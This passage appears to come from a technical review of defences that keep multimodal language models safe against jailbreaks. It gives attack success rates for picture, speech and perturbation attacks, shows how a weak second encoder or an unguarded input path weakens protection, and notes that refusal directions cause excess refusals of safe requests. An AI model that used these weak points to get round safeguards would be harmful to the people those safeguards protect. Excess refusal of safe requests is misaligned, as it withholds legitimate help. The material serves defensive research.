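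PAT has the opposite gap. It nearly halved the success rate of logic attacks, but FigStep succeeded 37% of the time with PAT and 36% without a defence. The success rate of query-relevant attacks did fall, from 32% to 25%, so text added to the prompt can slightly affect how the language model responds to a picture.

The vision-only row describes a hardened encoder. Lu and colleagues tested connector training by itself against only the two picture attacks, so there is no matching row for it. The closest evidence is their experiment on Bunny, where the rates for all three text attacks were the same with and without the connector step. When a request has no picture, the connector has nothing to process, so its safety training cannot affect the response.

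### Two encoders for one picture

Developers sometimes give a model two encoders because each captures details the other misses. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested how this affects robustness. They combined AdvXL-G, a robust encoder, with a second encoder in LLaVA and gave each its own trained connector. They then perturbed pictures using the gradients of the complete model. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs:

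| Encoders | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL-G | 68.02% | 59.92% | 52.12% | 41.26% |
| CLIP | 75.66% | 34.72% | 34.80% | 33.82% |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 76.26% | 35.12% | 32.56% | 30.20% |
| FARE | 66.72% | 44.70% | 42.50% | 39.66% |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 67.90% | 44.60% | 42.82% | 39.98% |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 68.58% | 59.20% | 52.10% | 40.14% |

At 2/255, adding CLIP to AdvXL-G cut accuracy from 59.92% to 35.12%, and adding FARE cut it to 44.60%. Both results were almost the same as with CLIP or FARE alone. Adding a second robust encoder, AdvXL-H, made little difference, so the loss came from the less robust encoder rather than from using two encoders. On COCO captions, AdvXL-G helped a little more. Paired with CLIP, it scored 26.3 at 2/255, compared with 20.6 for CLIP alone and 102.4 for AdvXL-G alone.

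The weaker encoder has so much influence because both encoders receive the same perturbed picture. Suppose the robust path multiplies a small change by 1 and the weak path multiplies it by 10. If the language model uses a weighted average, with weight w on the weak path, the largest possible change is

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 10 = 1 + 9w

With equal weights this is 5.5, and with w = 0.9 it is 9.1. The robust path dilutes the perturbation but doesn't block it.

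Ordinary training probably increases w. Malik and colleagues used LLaVA's standard training, where the pictures are clean and CLIP's features are more useful than AdvXL-G's. With both encoders, accuracy on clean pictures was close to that of CLIP alone, which is consistent with the language model relying mainly on CLIP.

In a separate test, LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 68.02% on pictures perturbed by up to 4/255 to attack LLaVA with CLIP, the same as on clean pictures. This suggests that the language model in the combined model may have received correct features from AdvXL-G but relied on false ones from CLIP. That isn't certain, because the attacks on the combined model also used gradients through AdvXL-G. Training with perturbed pictures might teach a language model which encoder to rely on when their features conflict, but Malik and colleagues didn't try it.

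The pair with CLIP may score even lower than 35% under a stronger attack. CLIP alone scored about 34% at every perturbation limit, perhaps because the model can answer some questions without using the picture, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 4.28% at 2/255. Malik and colleagues didn't run that attack on the pair with CLIP, but they did run it on the pair with FARE. That pair's caption score fell to 54.0 at 2/255, compared with 54.5 for FARE alone and 89.7 for AdvXL-G alone.

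Adding CLIP raised accuracy on clean pictures by about eight points, so the change would look like an improvement in ordinary tests. A developer who added CLIP to a system with an invariance defence could lose most of the protection without changing any weights in the defended connector. This is an inference, because the experiment used a robust encoder and ordinary connectors.

One remedy is to alter the image before it is sent to the two encoders. The random noise tested in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* would reach both, but the benefit described earlier was for LLaVA with CLIP as its only encoder.

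### Speech and other kinds of input

Multimodal models usually have a separate encoder and connector for each kind of input, as *SEA* explains (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind ProEAT). An image connector therefore has no role when a request arrives as speech.

One benchmark presents the same harmful requests as text, video or sound. With Qwen-Audio, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time as text and 47.2% as speech. With Qwen2-Audio, they succeeded more often as text (14.7%) than as speech (7.7%), but the rate rose to 24.1% when part of the request was spoken and part typed. A check on either path alone would receive only part of such a request.

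Low rates can also mean that the model didn't understand the input. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by asking each model to describe the input and counting only the inputs it described correctly. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms and tested 11 models that accept text, pictures and sound.

All 11 models had lower safety scores with two kinds of input than with one, and lower still when pictures and sound came together. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average attack success rate rose from 6.8% to 19.8% and then 27.5%. The increase was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 7.3% to 9.3% and then 11.3%, so a large increase isn't inevitable.

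Pan and colleagues then tested whether safety training for some kinds of input protects others. They trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four existing datasets, none of which contains sound. The pictures in this test contain written words, and the figures are attack success rates:

| Safety training | Text | Picture and text | Speech and text | Picture, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
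| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (pictures and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (pictures and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Pan and colleagues emphasize the gaps that training left. By their measure, each dataset worked best on the kind of input it contained, and even the best-trained model gave harmful answers to a fifth of the requests that combined all three kinds. But there was also substantial transfer between kinds of input. Training on VLGuard, which contains no recordings, cut the attack success rate for speech by about two thirds.

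This transfer also suggests that the protection was in the language model, which the image and audio paths share. Training on pictures and text does not update the audio encoder or its connector. If MiniCPM-o keeps its image and audio connectors separate, the improvement on speech must therefore have come from the language model. Safety training confined to the image connector could not have produced that improvement, and replacing the language model would remove it.

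Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into other forms, including speech. Training on the converted data made models only slightly safer on those forms than training on the original data did. Relative to the room for improvement, the gain was smallest when inputs combined pictures, speech and text.

Perturbed speech is a harder test. Alexos, Peri and colleagues, working at Amazon, studied it in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*. They used adversarial training on a model with a speech encoder, a small module that shortens its output, and a language model of three billion parameters. The training data included about 4 hours of harmful spoken questions and 150 hours of harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers that were safe:

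| Training | No perturbation | Strongest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training on speech | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training on speech | 100.0% | 71.2% |

Ordinary safety training lost half its effect under attack even though it used the right kind of input. Adversarial training kept more of its effect, but the true safety rates are probably lower than reported, because the automatic judge caught only 65% of unsafe answers in a check against human labels. The test was also small, with 66 recordings.

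Alexos and colleagues also state that text-based defences do not extend to adversarial audio. They didn't test this directly, and it doesn't conflict with the MiniCPM-o results, because the speech in those tests had no adversarial perturbations. They tested no images, so their work can't show whether a defence trained on perturbed speech would help with perturbed images.

SEA is meant to avoid the expense of collecting harmful examples for every new kind of input. It starts with the encoder's output for a blank picture or silent recording and adjusts those vectors, with the whole model frozen, until the model describes them as showing a chosen harmful activity or product. The adjusted vectors replace real examples in safety training. Producing one set takes up to 24 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

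SEA could also help a developer who has a defended connector but no harmful images for refitting it. Its vectors depend on one encoder's feature space and one language model's responses, so the developer would have to produce new ones after replacing either model. Training on these vectors can't correct a weakness in the encoder, because they never pass through it.

### Can other safeguards cover the rest?

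The evidence supports much of the argument that connector training closes one path and that joint training or checks on inputs and answers can cover the others. However, these additional safeguards often provide most of the protection.

How much it helps to close one path depends on whether attackers can choose another. The average success rate matters if attacks arrive in a fixed mixture, but the highest rate matters more if an attacker can choose among paths. In mPLUG-Owl2, the robust encoder cut the average over five attack types from 43.4% to 32.0%, but the highest rate fell only from 69% to 63% because template attacks still worked. Closing the picture path helps more when the language model already refuses typed requests reliably, as Q-MLLM's did.

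ProEAT added a second stage of joint training because training the projector alone might not generalize to other attacks. Joint training did cover typed text, but only by making the defence depend more on one language model's weights.

Another approach strengthens refusal inside the language model, after all the input paths have joined. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions found with text also improve safety on pictures and video. Their strength varies between models and layers, and they cause too many refusals of safe requests unless corrected for the difference between text and other inputs. The paper's method, MARS, includes such a correction, but some excess refusals remain. MARS needs no multimodal safety data, so a developer could repeat it after swapping a component.

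Checks on the model's answers can in principle cover every input path, because all harmful answers come out the same way, but in practice they can miss a lot. Pan and colleagues tested ECSO, which checks for harmful answers and prompts the model for safer ones, on MiniCPM-o. The attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 33.5% with pictures, from 49.8% to 35.7% with speech, and from 61.3% to 34.2% with both, but didn't change with text alone. Training on VLGuard worked better in all four cases.

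A separate input guard must work on every kind of input it receives. In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, which was built for conversations about images, on pictures without any conversation. It classified every picture as safe, but its accuracy was still 64.2% because most of the test pictures were harmless.

OmniGuard, their own guard, accepts text, pictures, video and sound. To test transfer, they left each kind of input out of the safety training in turn:

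| Kind of input | F1 when included in training | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Pictures | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Sound | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The published averages are 81.8 and 79.4, but these match only the first three rows. With sound included, the averages are about 77.5 and 75.8. Either way, the guard lost little when its training omitted one kind of input. It transferred better than MiniCPM-o's safety training did, although classifying a request is easier than answering it safely. OmniGuard also starts from a model that already understands all four kinds of input, so the result doesn't apply to a guard that has never processed sound.

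Like other detectors outside the model, such a guard is unaffected by a swap, and it can also assess inputs together. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a person on a rooftop with the words "I want to fly". Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. A detector in the image connector would be right to accept the photograph, and only a safeguard that also receives the words could detect the risk.
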